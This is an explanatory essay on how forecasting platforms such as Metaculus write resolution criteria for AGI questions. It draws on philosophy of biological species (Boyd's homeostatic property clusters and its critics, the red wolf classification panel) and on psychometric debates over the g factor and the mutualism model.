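# Whether General Intelligence Has Sharp Criteria, and How Forecasting Questions About It Should Resolve

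## What a forecasting question needs, and why general intelligence is hard to fit to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level. Companies set it as a goal and some governments mention it in policy documents, but no definition is universally accepted. Forecasting websites ask when AGI will arrive, and each question needs a written rule for what counts as arrival. Writing that rule raises a problem philosophers have already met in other categories with unclear boundaries, especially biological species.

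Events in 2026 show the difficulty. On 3 September OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (both quoted in Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Yet in June the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was 23 June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and February 2033 for a stricter "general" system. Some of the gap may come from new evidence, since forecasters in June had not seen Astra, but some certainly comes from different uses of the term. Metaculus users were predicting when a system would pass a fixed list of tests. Brockman and Huang named no definition, test or threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent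 Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field.

### How a question works

A forecasting question has a short text, such as "Will X happen by 2030?", followed by resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the answer. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract because they fix what forecasters are predicting and how the platform will score them. A background section may explain the topic, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. The writer also sets a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, when the answer should be known, though this date is only a guess if the timing of the event is unknown.

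A person, a panel or a computer program must then apply the rule and resolve the question. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this, and its competition rules leave the final decision to its "sole discretion". For questions it expects to rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group whose judgement decides the resolution.

A date question resolves to a date, so forecasters spread their probability over the calendar instead of giving one number, as they would for a yes-or-no question. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a date question that opened on 18 January 2020 and can run until 1 January 2200. The forecast in June 2026 was widely spread, with the middle half of the probability running from November 2026 to March 2032. The question resolves to the day the criteria were met, even if the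 administrators confirm it much later.

Some Metaculus questions end without an answer, and nobody is scored on them. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They annul it when what happened is clear but the criteria don't settle the answer, or when an assumption behind the question turns out to be false.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster's score over N questions is the average, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)². A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

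Forecasters argue about wording because the resolver's decision can greatly change their scores. A person who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the resolver decides yes and 0.64 if the resolver decides no. By Metaculus' own count, a model that weighted forecasters by their skill had an average Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, against 0.108 for the crowd forecast without that weighting. A change of 0.60 on one question would shift the average over six hundred questions by 0.001, about the same as that difference.

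Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend catching bad questions early with the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who knows every fact about the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" has trouble passing because states now fight without declaring war, and the clairvoyant would need to know whether a "special military operation" counts. The guidelines also give an AI example, whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant would need to know what a goal is and how to tell one type from another.

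The guidelines suggest replacing the big question with several small ones. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", a writer can ask whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency. Tetlock described a drawback of this in a class published by Edge (2015). Tournament questions have to be "rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro", while the issues people care about are macro. He proposed clusters of small questions as a bridge, but someone still has to decide how much each small answer should count toward the big one.

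### Three ways to fail

Operationalisation means replacing a vague concept with something people can observe or measure, and it can go wrong in more than one place.

A forecasting question may be hard to resolve because its words are vague. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear who had won. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away, which left open whether it was a restaurant and whether it was selling anything. An arbiter had to decide, and was not sure of having decided correctly, according to Gil in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities. A bet on whether "AGI" will exist by some date, with no further text,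 would be harder to settle, because people agree on what meat is but not on what AGI is.

A precisely worded question may still measure something other than what its writer cares about. Gil relays a case from the betting site Polymarket, where traders bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rule subtracted the account's total at the start of the week from its total at the end, so deleting tweets lowered the count. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he would delete tweets, and he did. The final count was exact but no longer had much to do with how often he tweeted. At least one trader made $30,000 and at least one lost $15,000.

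Milder versions turn up often. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of what most people would call a technicality. AGI questions are an obvious place to expect this. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, one user opened a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on whether a system could satisfy the stricter Metaculus criteria without being AGI. The price stood at 76%. The market checks a precise rule against a vague one, since it resolves on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI. That vagueness and the market's tiny size make the price weak evidence of anything beyond a common worry.

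Finally, the evidence may never be gathered. Traders on Tradesports once bet on whether North Korea would test a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The department declined to comment on an intelligence matter, so the contract settled as "no". Gil classes this as misaligned wording, since official confirmation stood in for the launch itself. It seems better to treat it as a separate problem, because the wording was clear and described the right event. A fall-back source, which the Metaculus guidelines tell writers to think about, might have let the contract settle correctly.

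AGI questions run a serious risk of lacking the evidence to resolve them, because a demanding test of general ability takes money and organisation, and no one is obliged to run it. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones. It also warns that a question leans towards "no" when showing that the event occurred would take a lot of research. If nobody runs the test, an AGI question can stay open or resolve "no" whatever the machines can do. A week after Astra's release, AGI Society could compare the model with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as components of it had not been directly evaluated in the model.

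Under the Metaculus guidelines, resolution criteria should leave the resolver little discretion. Gil agrees that this usually helps, but points out that when a question writer can't find a precise rule that tracks the thing of interest, looser wording and a trusted arbiter may work better, because the arbiter can follow the spirit of the question. But forecasters then also have to predict how the arbiter will decide.

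### What people have meant by AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Its spread owes more to computer scientists who, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on machines that did one thing, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* and describes the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing the real work and everyone else. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, told Musser in *AI labs are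 claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who talked of building thinking machines were regarded as cranks.

The meaning of AGI has changed since. In 1970 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and common definitions dropped the physical world. According to Mitchell, AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, Musser reports, many people have used "AGI" for something well above human level, though breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were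 general but barely articulate. Based on that distinction, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

Some current definitions of general intelligence are about cognition. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by how well they perform a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American notes that they did not specify which tasks, or how many a system must master before it stops being narrow. The scheme gives question writers terms to use, but they must still choose the tasks and set the threshold.

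OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A new law that altered which kinds of work people will pay for could therefore change the date of AGI with no change in any machine. Brockman, OpenAI's president, now uses the term more loosely. At the Astra briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A company can use a vague term when no contract depends on it, but a forecasting site needs a precise one because forecasters' scores always depend on it.

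Test-based definitions list tests for a system to pass and put less emphasis on cognition and economics. The stricter Metaculus question, whose criteria Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, requires a single unified software system to meet several criteria, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In that test, judges trying to expose the machine exchange text, images and audio with it.

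These definitions can classify the same system differently on the same day, and more facts about the system won't necessarily settle the disagreement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that this is because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good in some way, so people with different values will draw the boundary in different places. If that is right, the clairvoyant in Tetlock's test could know everything that every future machine will do and still have to ask which sense of "general intelligence" the question's writer meant.

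A modest way round this is to use what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a "deflationary" definition, which people adopt only to compare systems consistently, without claiming that it is the true standard. Resolution criteria are naturally read this way. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that writers who begin with such definitions end up making value judgments anyway. Their example is the DeepMind scheme, which is meant to provide a common language but leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

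### Sharp conditions and clusters

Much of this argument assumes that a correct definition exists. A concept has necessary and sufficient conditions when a list of requirements determines, in every case, whether the concept applies. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all falls under the concept. For example, every closed flat figure with three straight sides is a triangle, and nothing else is.

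Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "game" has no sharp criteria. Chess has rules, an opponent and a winner, but patience has no opponent, children's ring dances have no winner, and a child bouncing a ball off a wall may not even have rules. Philosophers call "game" a cluster concept, because a thing counts as a game if it has enough of a set of properties (such as rules, players, skill, amusement and a way of winning), and it can lack any one of them. Bernard Suits disputed the example in *The Grasshopper* (1978) and defined playing a game as, roughly, a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which fits golf well but ring dances badly. His attempt suggests caution about AGI too, since the lack of an agreed definition so far doesn't prove that there is none.

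Cluster concepts have borderline cases, which have some of the properties but not all. A man who times his walk to work each morning and tries to beat his record has a rule, a way of winning and some amusement, but no opponent. You could know everything about his walk, including his thoughts, and still be unsure whether he is playing a game. If AGI is a cluster concept, the clairvoyant may be similarly unsure whether an AI system is AGI if it proves theorems, holds a conversation and does most of an office job, but learns little from experience and cannot make coffee.

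A question writer can still make the question resolvable by setting a threshold, such as having eight properties out of ten or passing four named tests. Forecasters then predict when a system will meet that threshold, though another writer could have set a different one for equally good reasons. If whatever produces one of the properties tends to produce the others, systems will meet most reasonable thresholds at about the same time, and the choice of threshold will hardly affect the forecast. If the properties develop separately, the choice could move the date by years. Biologists have long faced a similar choice in defining species, and the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that causal mechanisms make a species' properties tend to occur together.

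## How biologists and philosophers classify species, which have no sharp boundaries

Species were long the standard example of a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organised and so supports reliable inference. A vet who has learned how one tiger's liver works can treat the next tiger with some confidence. The traditional explanation of why such inferences work was essentialism, the view that all members of a kind share a set of properties, each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it.

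On the essentialist view, a kind has an essence that determines which things belong to it and explains their other shared properties. Gold fits this view well, because all atoms with 79 protons, and no others, are gold, and the proton number also explains gold's chemical behaviour. Nobody has found anything that does both for a species.

### Why species have no essence

An essentialist about tigers needs a property that every tiger has and nothing else has. Stripes and four legs won't do, since tigers can be born white and can lose a leg. Genetic variation is normal too, since natural selection works on inherited differences between members of a species. Even if biologists found a stretch of DNA that all living tigers and no other animals shared, a cub born tomorrow could have a mutation in it and still be a tiger. The philosopher Matthew Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, adds that a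 property shared by all and only the members of a group would not automatically be the group's essence.

Species also change. An animal belongs to the same species as its parents by any ordinary test, yet a long enough line of parents and offspring leads from one species to another. An essence broad enough to cover every generation would put the whole line in one species, while a narrower one would put some mother and her child in different species.

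Hybrids also make species hard to separate. Grey wolves, coyotes and domestic dogs can interbreed and produce fertile young. Such crossing is far more common in the evolutionary history of many species than biologists used to recognise, according to the US National Academies' *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf and the Red Wolf* (2019), so experts may disagree about exactly how to classify an animal.

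One response is to define species by how populations relate to each other instead of by what is inside each animal. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined species as groups of interbreeding natural populations that are reproductively isolated from other such groups. But interbreeding doesn't always sort populations into separate groups. The greenish warbler, a small songbird, lives in a ring of populations around the Tibetan Plateau. The populations grade into one another around the southern side, but the two that meet in central Siberia behave as separate species. Suppose population A breeds with B, B with C, and so on to Z, but A does not breed with Z. If any two populations that interbreed belong to the same species, then A and Z do too. Separating A from Z requires drawing a boundary between two neighbours that interbreed.

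Biologists call this a ring species, and clean cases are rare. Miguel Alcaide and colleagues reported in *Genomic divergence in a ring species complex* (2014) that gene flow around the warblers' ring had been interrupted in more than one place in the past, and that the two Siberian forms had occasionally interbred. These findings make the warblers a weaker example of a ring species, but they do little to establish a sharp boundary between species.

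Essentialism still has defenders. Michael Devitt argued in 2008 that something must explain why members of a species reliably share traits such as their number of horns, and that the only plausible explanation is an intrinsic property, probably largely genetic. Slater accepts that the clustering of traits needs explaining, but asks why there should be only one explanation. Historians also dispute how many biologists before Darwin were essentialists. *"Species" in the Stanford Encyclopedia updated*, a 2007 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, attributes the story that they were essentialists largely to Mayr.

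### Boyd's theory

Richard Boyd, a philosopher at Cornell University, kept the essentialist idea that something causes a kind's properties to go together, and dropped the requirement that every member have all of them. He called the result a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), an essay mainly about ethics, sets out the theory in eleven clauses. In plainer words they are:

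1. Certain properties occur together in nature in an important number of cases.
2. This is not a statistical accident. Either the presence of some of the properties favours the presence of the others, or underlying mechanisms tend to keep them together, or both.
3. The clustering matters causally, because things that have many of the properties together produce important effects.
4. People have a word that they apply to things with most of the properties.
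5. Nobody can work out the word's definition from its meaning alone. Some or all of the properties, with some or all of the mechanisms, define it, and scientists have to find out which.
6. Some things have only part of the cluster, or only some of the mechanisms operate in them.
7. How much each property and mechanism then counts towards membership, if anything settles the matter, is a question for scientific theory and not for the dictionary.
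8. In some of these cases nothing settles it. Someone who knew all the relevant facts and all the true theories would have no reason to count the thing in rather than out, assuming that the choice has to be yes or no.
9. The cluster and its mechanisms matter enough to explanation for the word to name a natural kind.
10. Nobody can replace the word with a much less vague one and still name a natural kind. The sharper word would either mark distinctions that are irrelevant to explanation and prediction, or ignore similarities that are relevant.
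11. The cluster has a history, as a nation does. Its properties and mechanisms can change over time, or differ from place to place, while it remains the same cluster and the word keeps its definition.

Species are Boyd's leading example. Wolves tend to share a skull shape, a way of hunting and a range of calls. Interbreeding spreads genes through the population, which helps keep these traits together. Boyd's mechanisms also include reproductive isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures, limits on how embryos can develop, and organisms' effects on their surroundings. A wolf need not have every typical trait, but inferences from one wolf to another are still usually safe.

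The eighth clause concerns cases that remain unsettled even when all the relevant facts are known. For example, a bird population on an island may have been diverging from its mainland relatives for a long time. The two groups still mate when they meet, but less often than they once did, and their mixed young survive a little less well. A biologist could record every mating and sequence every genome and still have good reasons to count one species and good reasons to count two. Boyd (1991) argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that evolutionary theory leads us to expect such cases, because a new species forms through populations intermediate between it and its parent species.

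A biologist who can describe two bird populations as "partly separated" has left nothing out. The difficulty arises only when the answer must be yes or no, as it must for most forecasting questions. Even Tetlock's clairvoyant, who can see the future, could not resolve "Will these birds be a separate species by 2050?" without a rule for how much separation is enough.

A writer can always define a sharp boundary between species. A committee could declare, for example, that two populations are different species whenever at least 2% of their DNA differs. Boyd's tenth clause concerns the drawbacks of doing this. Two pairs of populations, one differing by 1.9% and the other by 2.1%, might be alike in every way that a biologist cares about, yet the rule would count only the second pair as two species. It would also treat the pair at 2.1% just like a pair at 10%. Boyd objects that such refinements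 mislead because they hide the variation on which evolution depends.

Boyd doesn't object to sharp conventions in general. He contrasts "gene", whose definition should depend almost entirely on how the world works, with "fish fork", whose definition can be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. The law requires consent, a psychological matter, but lawmakers could have authorized different clergy to conduct weddings. Resolution criteria are usually mixed in the same way. A forecasting question can ask about a real ability and still use a pass mark its author picked.

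The tenth clause can also turn out to be false of a particular word. Chemists replaced a looser notion of gold with one based on the proton number and lost nothing by it. Saying that a word names a cluster of Boyd's sort is partly a prediction that nobody will find a comparably precise criterion for it. That prediction looks very safe for species, because the theory of evolution explains why their boundaries are blurred. For other words, the prediction needs a separate argument.

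In later work Boyd distinguished between programmatic and explanatory definitions. A programmatic definition identifies a kind by the job the category does in some field of inquiry. An explanatory definition gives the properties and mechanisms that enable the category to do that job. Chemists could agree that acids are the substances that react with bases in certain ways long before they could explain those reactions by the donation of protons. Similarly, biologists can agree that species are the groups their generalisations about anatomy, behaviour and ecology refer to, while disagreeing about whether interbreeding or something else holds the groups together. Evidence can help with that disagreement, but it helps much less when people want the category for different jobs, as seems true of those who define AGI by the work it could replace and those who define it by cognitive tasks.

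### Species as individuals, and species as many things

The biologist Michael Ghiselin (in 1974) and the philosopher David Hull (in 1978) argued that a species is an individual, like a particular organism or a country, rather than a kind, like gold. Anything with 79 protons is gold, wherever it forms. But if tigers died out and identical animals evolved on a distant planet, Hull would not count them as tigers, because they would not belong to the same line of descent. On this view, a species begins, changes, sometimes splits, and ends for good. A tiger is part of its species, as a cell is part of a body, and "tiger" works like a proper name. Tigers can differ from one another because the parts of an individual need not be alike, and the species can change over time because an individual can change a great deal and remain the same individual.

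Slater reports that the view that species are individuals has broad support among philosophers and biologists. He is sceptical of it, and notes that it doesn't easily extend to other biological categories, such as genes, proteins and cells, where scientists also make reliable inferences without strict definitions. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, by Ingo Brigandt, disputes the premise that natural kinds cannot evolve, and Boyd's eleventh clause is meant to allow them to. Treating species as individuals also doesn't make their edges sharp. Deciding whether a population halfway through splitting is one species or two would be no easier than deciding whether an amoeba halfway through dividing is one organism or two.

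Pluralists hold that there are several correct ways to divide organisms into species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with monists, who think biologists should look for the one right definition. John Dupré argues that people with different interests group organisms differently, and that all of these groupings are real. A cook has good reason to group onions and garlic separately from lilies, though botanists have traditionally put all three in one family.

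In a 1992 paper, Marc Ereshefsky proposed, on biological grounds, replacing the word "species" with more specific terms for the groups produced by interbreeding, by adaptation to a particular way of life and by common descent. These processes are separate, and the groups they produce need not have the same members. Bacteria, for example, reproduce without mating, so a definition based on interbreeding fits them badly, but they can still be grouped by ancestry or way of life.

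Biologists' practice gives pluralism some support. R. L. Mayden counted at least 22 definitions of species in 1997, and the choice among them affects how many species biologists count. *The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) compared classifications of the same organisms under a phylogenetic definition, which relies on evolutionary descent and distinguishing traits, and under other definitions. The phylogenetic definition gave 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. A monist can reply that some definitions are worse than others, and the differing counts don't refute that. But monists have had a long time to identify the worse ones, and biologists still use several definitions. Boyd's theory can account for much of this because it ties natural kinds to the inferences people use them for, and different inferences may need different groups.

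### How much of the grouping is ours

If people's purposes help determine what counts as a kind, perhaps people, rather than nature, make the groups. Philosophers often associate this objection to Boyd with Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science. Boyd's 1991 paper quotes Hacking as writing of such categories that "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert". Boyd answered that this may be true of some clusters, but that in a great many others causes make the properties occur together. For example, animals with a wolf's skull also have a wolf's howl, however people classify them.

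In *On Boyd*, a reply published alongside Boyd's paper, Hacking (1991) protested that he had mentioned the sentence without asserting it, and had attributed the idea "a little maliciously" to the linguist George Lakoff. He himself only conjectured that a great many words of this type depend on social factors. He called Boyd's theory the best recent contribution to the study of natural kinds, and said that his own tradition had never cared about necessary and sufficient conditions. So the objection that people do the grouping is weak against Boyd's account of species, and Hacking did not press it in his reply.

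Hacking objected when Boyd extended the theory to categories of people, such as "multiple personality". People may change when they learn how others classify them, and the classification then changes to fit them. Boyd replied that classifying people affects them only through ordinary causes, so there is still a fact about what they are like, and that economists can generalise about unemployment and wages regardless. Hacking doubted that talk of ordinary causes meant much, and said that even if it did, it left out the interesting part, how people and their classifications affect each other. Both points seem right, but Hacking's matters more to anyone writing a rule. Wolves don't adjust to a taxonomist's checklist, but an AI developer can read a published test and train a system to pass it. The system may then pass without the other abilities that used to go with passing.

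In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and another starts. This problem applies to species. For example, two populations of wild dogs might hunt different prey in different habitats but exchange genes where their ranges meet. A biologist who looks at gene exchange would count one species, and one who looks at selection pressures would count two. Both mechanisms are real, and both are on Boyd's list. Craver doubts that a theory that leaves this choice open can objectively settle what the kinds are.

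He also sees a threat of regress. If things belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism holds their properties together, something has to make two mechanisms the same type, and appealing to further mechanisms only repeats the question. One reply is to rely on a single actual mechanism, such as one particular network of interbreeding animals, instead of a type. This may work for species, but it has odd results for other kinds. Slater points out that the mechanisms that maintain his liver cells are separate from those that maintain his wife's, so he and she would have different kinds of liver cell.

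A defender of Boyd can also concede part of Craver's point. Our purposes may determine which mechanism we choose, while that mechanism still determines which animals belong together. The geneticist and the ecologist can then each answer their own question with evidence, though the theory doesn't determine whose question is the right one. This concession weakens Boyd's position, because he offered the theory as an alternative to convention. But it does so less than it first seems to, because he had already tied kinds to explanation and induction, which are things people do.

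### Clusters without a mechanism

Slater removes mechanisms from the definition because he thinks they are neither sufficient nor necessary for the reliable inferences that make a kind useful.

Slater argues that mechanisms holding a species' traits together are neither sufficient nor necessary for those traits to support predictions. They are not sufficient because a mechanism can be unreliable. For example, a thermostat keeps a guest room at a steady temperature while it is working, but if the wiring is faulty, guests can't count on a warm room. Adding a robot to switch the thermostat back on only raises the question of how reliable the robot is. Mechanisms are not necessary because a species' traits can stay together for a while without them. Selection that favours extremes, such as very small or very large beaks in birds, pulls a species apart, yet its traits may still support predictions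 over the few years that matter to a doctor or an ecologist. Reproduction looks like a mechanism that keeps traits together, since it copies them from parents to offspring. Slater replies that it is also inaccurate enough to allow evolution, so counting it as the mechanism only when traits happen to stay together explains little.

What matters in his account is whether the properties are stably found together. He compares them to a clique of friends. If you see Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long they stay. More formally, let F be a cluster of five properties, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be parts of it, such as three of the five. For many of these parts it must be true that

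F₁x ⇒ Fx, F₂x ⇒ Fx, and so on for any thing x,

where ⇒ means "makes it probable that", and having F means having a good many of the five. These links must also hold under the "what if" suppositions that matter to the field in question. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, the belief among anthropologists that people of wholly Native American descent have blood type O or A. If that is so, it is because of who happened to cross from Siberia thousands of years ago, and a warmer winter then might have changed it. An emergency doctor can rely on it all the same, because nothing that could happen on the way to hospital would change it.

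A cluster can therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another. Slater accepts this, though it makes his view less realist. He denies that it lets people invent kinds at will, since they can be wrong about whether the properties stay together.

If a set of abilities met Slater's condition, the exact threshold in a forecasting question would hardly matter, even if nobody knew why the abilities occur together. But mechanisms are still useful as evidence, because a pattern in past cases is a poor guide to a new type of case if nobody knows what produces the pattern. Slater allows that finding a mechanism may be an important part of learning whether a cluster is stable.

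### What happens when the law needs an answer

Conservation law has to be applied even though philosophers disagree about what a species is. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 defines "species" to include subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates, which lets officials protect a group without showing that it is a full species. The Act doesn't define a species in the ordinary sense, so officials rely on the best available science.

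Large sums can depend on how a species is classified. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. In January 2025 biologists argued that the fish had never been a separate species. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) compares their study with an earlier one that found a mouse subspecies in Colorado and Wyoming too similar to its relatives to deserve protection. That finding depended on assumptions about how to measure uncertainty and how much to value genetic variation, which scientists often leave unstated.

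The assumptions were easier to see with the red wolf. The animal once lived across much of the eastern United States, until habitat loss and extermination programmes reduced it to a remnant in Texas and Louisiana, where it interbred with coyotes. The US Fish and Wildlife Service captured some of the last animals to start a breeding colony. According to the National Academies, it chose those that looked and sounded like wolves, and supported its choices with an analysis of their enzymes. Their descendants now live in captivity and in a managed wild population in North Carolina.

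Later genetic studies found substantial coyote ancestry in these animals. The Spokesman-Review reported that opponents of the programme argued the wolves were hybrids and so did not qualify for federal protection. In March 2018 Congress directed the Fish and Wildlife Service to obtain an independent assessment, and the service turned to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies worded the panel's question as "Is the Red wolf a taxonomically valid species?" The panel also had to say whether the Mexican grey wolf was a valid subspecies.

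The nine members, chaired by the biologist Joseph Travis, had to define "valid" in terms they could test against evidence. They asked whether the historic red wolves had been a distinct lineage, whether today's red wolves are distinct from grey wolves and coyotes, and whether the historic and present populations are continuous. A strict reading of Mayr's definition might well have given a different answer, because red wolves and coyotes interbreed readily.

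The panel reviewed published research on anatomy, genetics, behaviour and ecology and collected no new data. Red wolves are larger than coyotes and smaller than grey wolves. Travis acknowledged that coyote and grey wolf genes had entered the population, but told reporters that red wolves "also have genes not seen in coyotes and gray wolves" (KSL, *Government-funded study says red wolves are distinct species*). The panel took those genes as a sign of some continuity with the older population.

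In March 2019, a National Academies panel concluded that the evidence supports classifying the red wolf as a distinct species. The weakest evidence was for continuity between today's animals and the historic red wolves. *Current Evidence Supports Classification of Red Wolf as a Distinct Species* (2019) explains that today's animals trace some of their ancestry to the historic population, but that nobody could firmly establish how continuous the two are without DNA from old specimens. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which paid for the study, already treated the red wolf as a species, so the finding didn't change its policy. But because the panel had published its criteria and named the missing evidence, a critic could dispute either one separately.

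## The view that general intelligence is one measurable capacity

The case for sharp criteria is strongest if general intelligence is a single quantity, like temperature. Good thermometers give nearly the same reading for a pan of water, so a question about when the water will reach 50°C needs no list of properties. A question about general intelligence would likewise need only a good instrument and a threshold. Psychologists have looked for such a quantity in people for more than a century, and some computer scientists have tried to define one for machines.

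### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to do better than average at arithmetic and at remembering strings of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is among the most replicable findings in their field. In 1927 Spearman proposed the g-factor theory to explain it. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes the theory's g, or general intelligence, as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly but that gives rise to people's test scores.

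Factor analysis is the statistical method behind g. It starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce them. With one factor, the model of a person's score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where zⱼ is the score, g is the person's level on the hidden factor (both in standard deviations from the average), and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skill at that particular test. The number λⱼ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on g. If the eⱼ terms are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

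Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with pattern puzzles and 0.40 with digit memory, and puzzles correlate 0.35 with digit memory. Loadings on g of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory reproduce all three correlations, because each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for example). The square of a loading is the share of the variance in a test's scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 25%, an average of 46%. In real batteries of varied tests, the average is usually between 40% and 50%.

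A single factor rarely accounts for all the correlations among test scores. Verbal tests correlate with each other more than g alone would predict, and so do spatial tests. Many psychologists therefore put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and narrower skills below those.

This view should appeal to question writers because it seems to matter little which tests a threshold uses. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports wide agreement that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing when psychologists use them correctly. Two sensible batteries would therefore rank people in much the same order. A person's result is also stable over time and predicts academic performance.

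The g factor describes differences between people. If a town's residents were clones who all got the same score on any given test, there would be no correlations between tests and no g factor, though the clones might reason as well as anyone. Finding g in a population therefore doesn't show that each person uses a single mechanism in every test. The correlations must have some explanation, but it could involve several causes.

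### A positive manifold without a common cause

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets more practice at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of new words. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces the idea to ecology, where the Lotka–Volterra equations describe how populations affect each other's growth. For each ability xᵢ, the model is

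dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Lᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Lᵢ

The left side is how fast the ability grows. On the right, aᵢ is a growth rate and Lᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, so the first term is growth without help. The second term adds up the help from every other ability j, and Mᵢⱼ sets how much j helps i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Lᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

In a model where vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow, each ability has a limit it would reach alone, and each point of one adds 0.3 points to the other's final level. A child with a limit of 100 for each ends up at about 143 on both. A child with limits of 120 for vocabulary and 100 for reasoning reaches about 165 and 149, so a higher vocabulary limit also raises reasoning. If the two limits vary independently and equally across many children, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. With more abilities connected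 in this way, all the tests would correlate positively, and factor analysis would extract a g factor even though the scores have no common cause.

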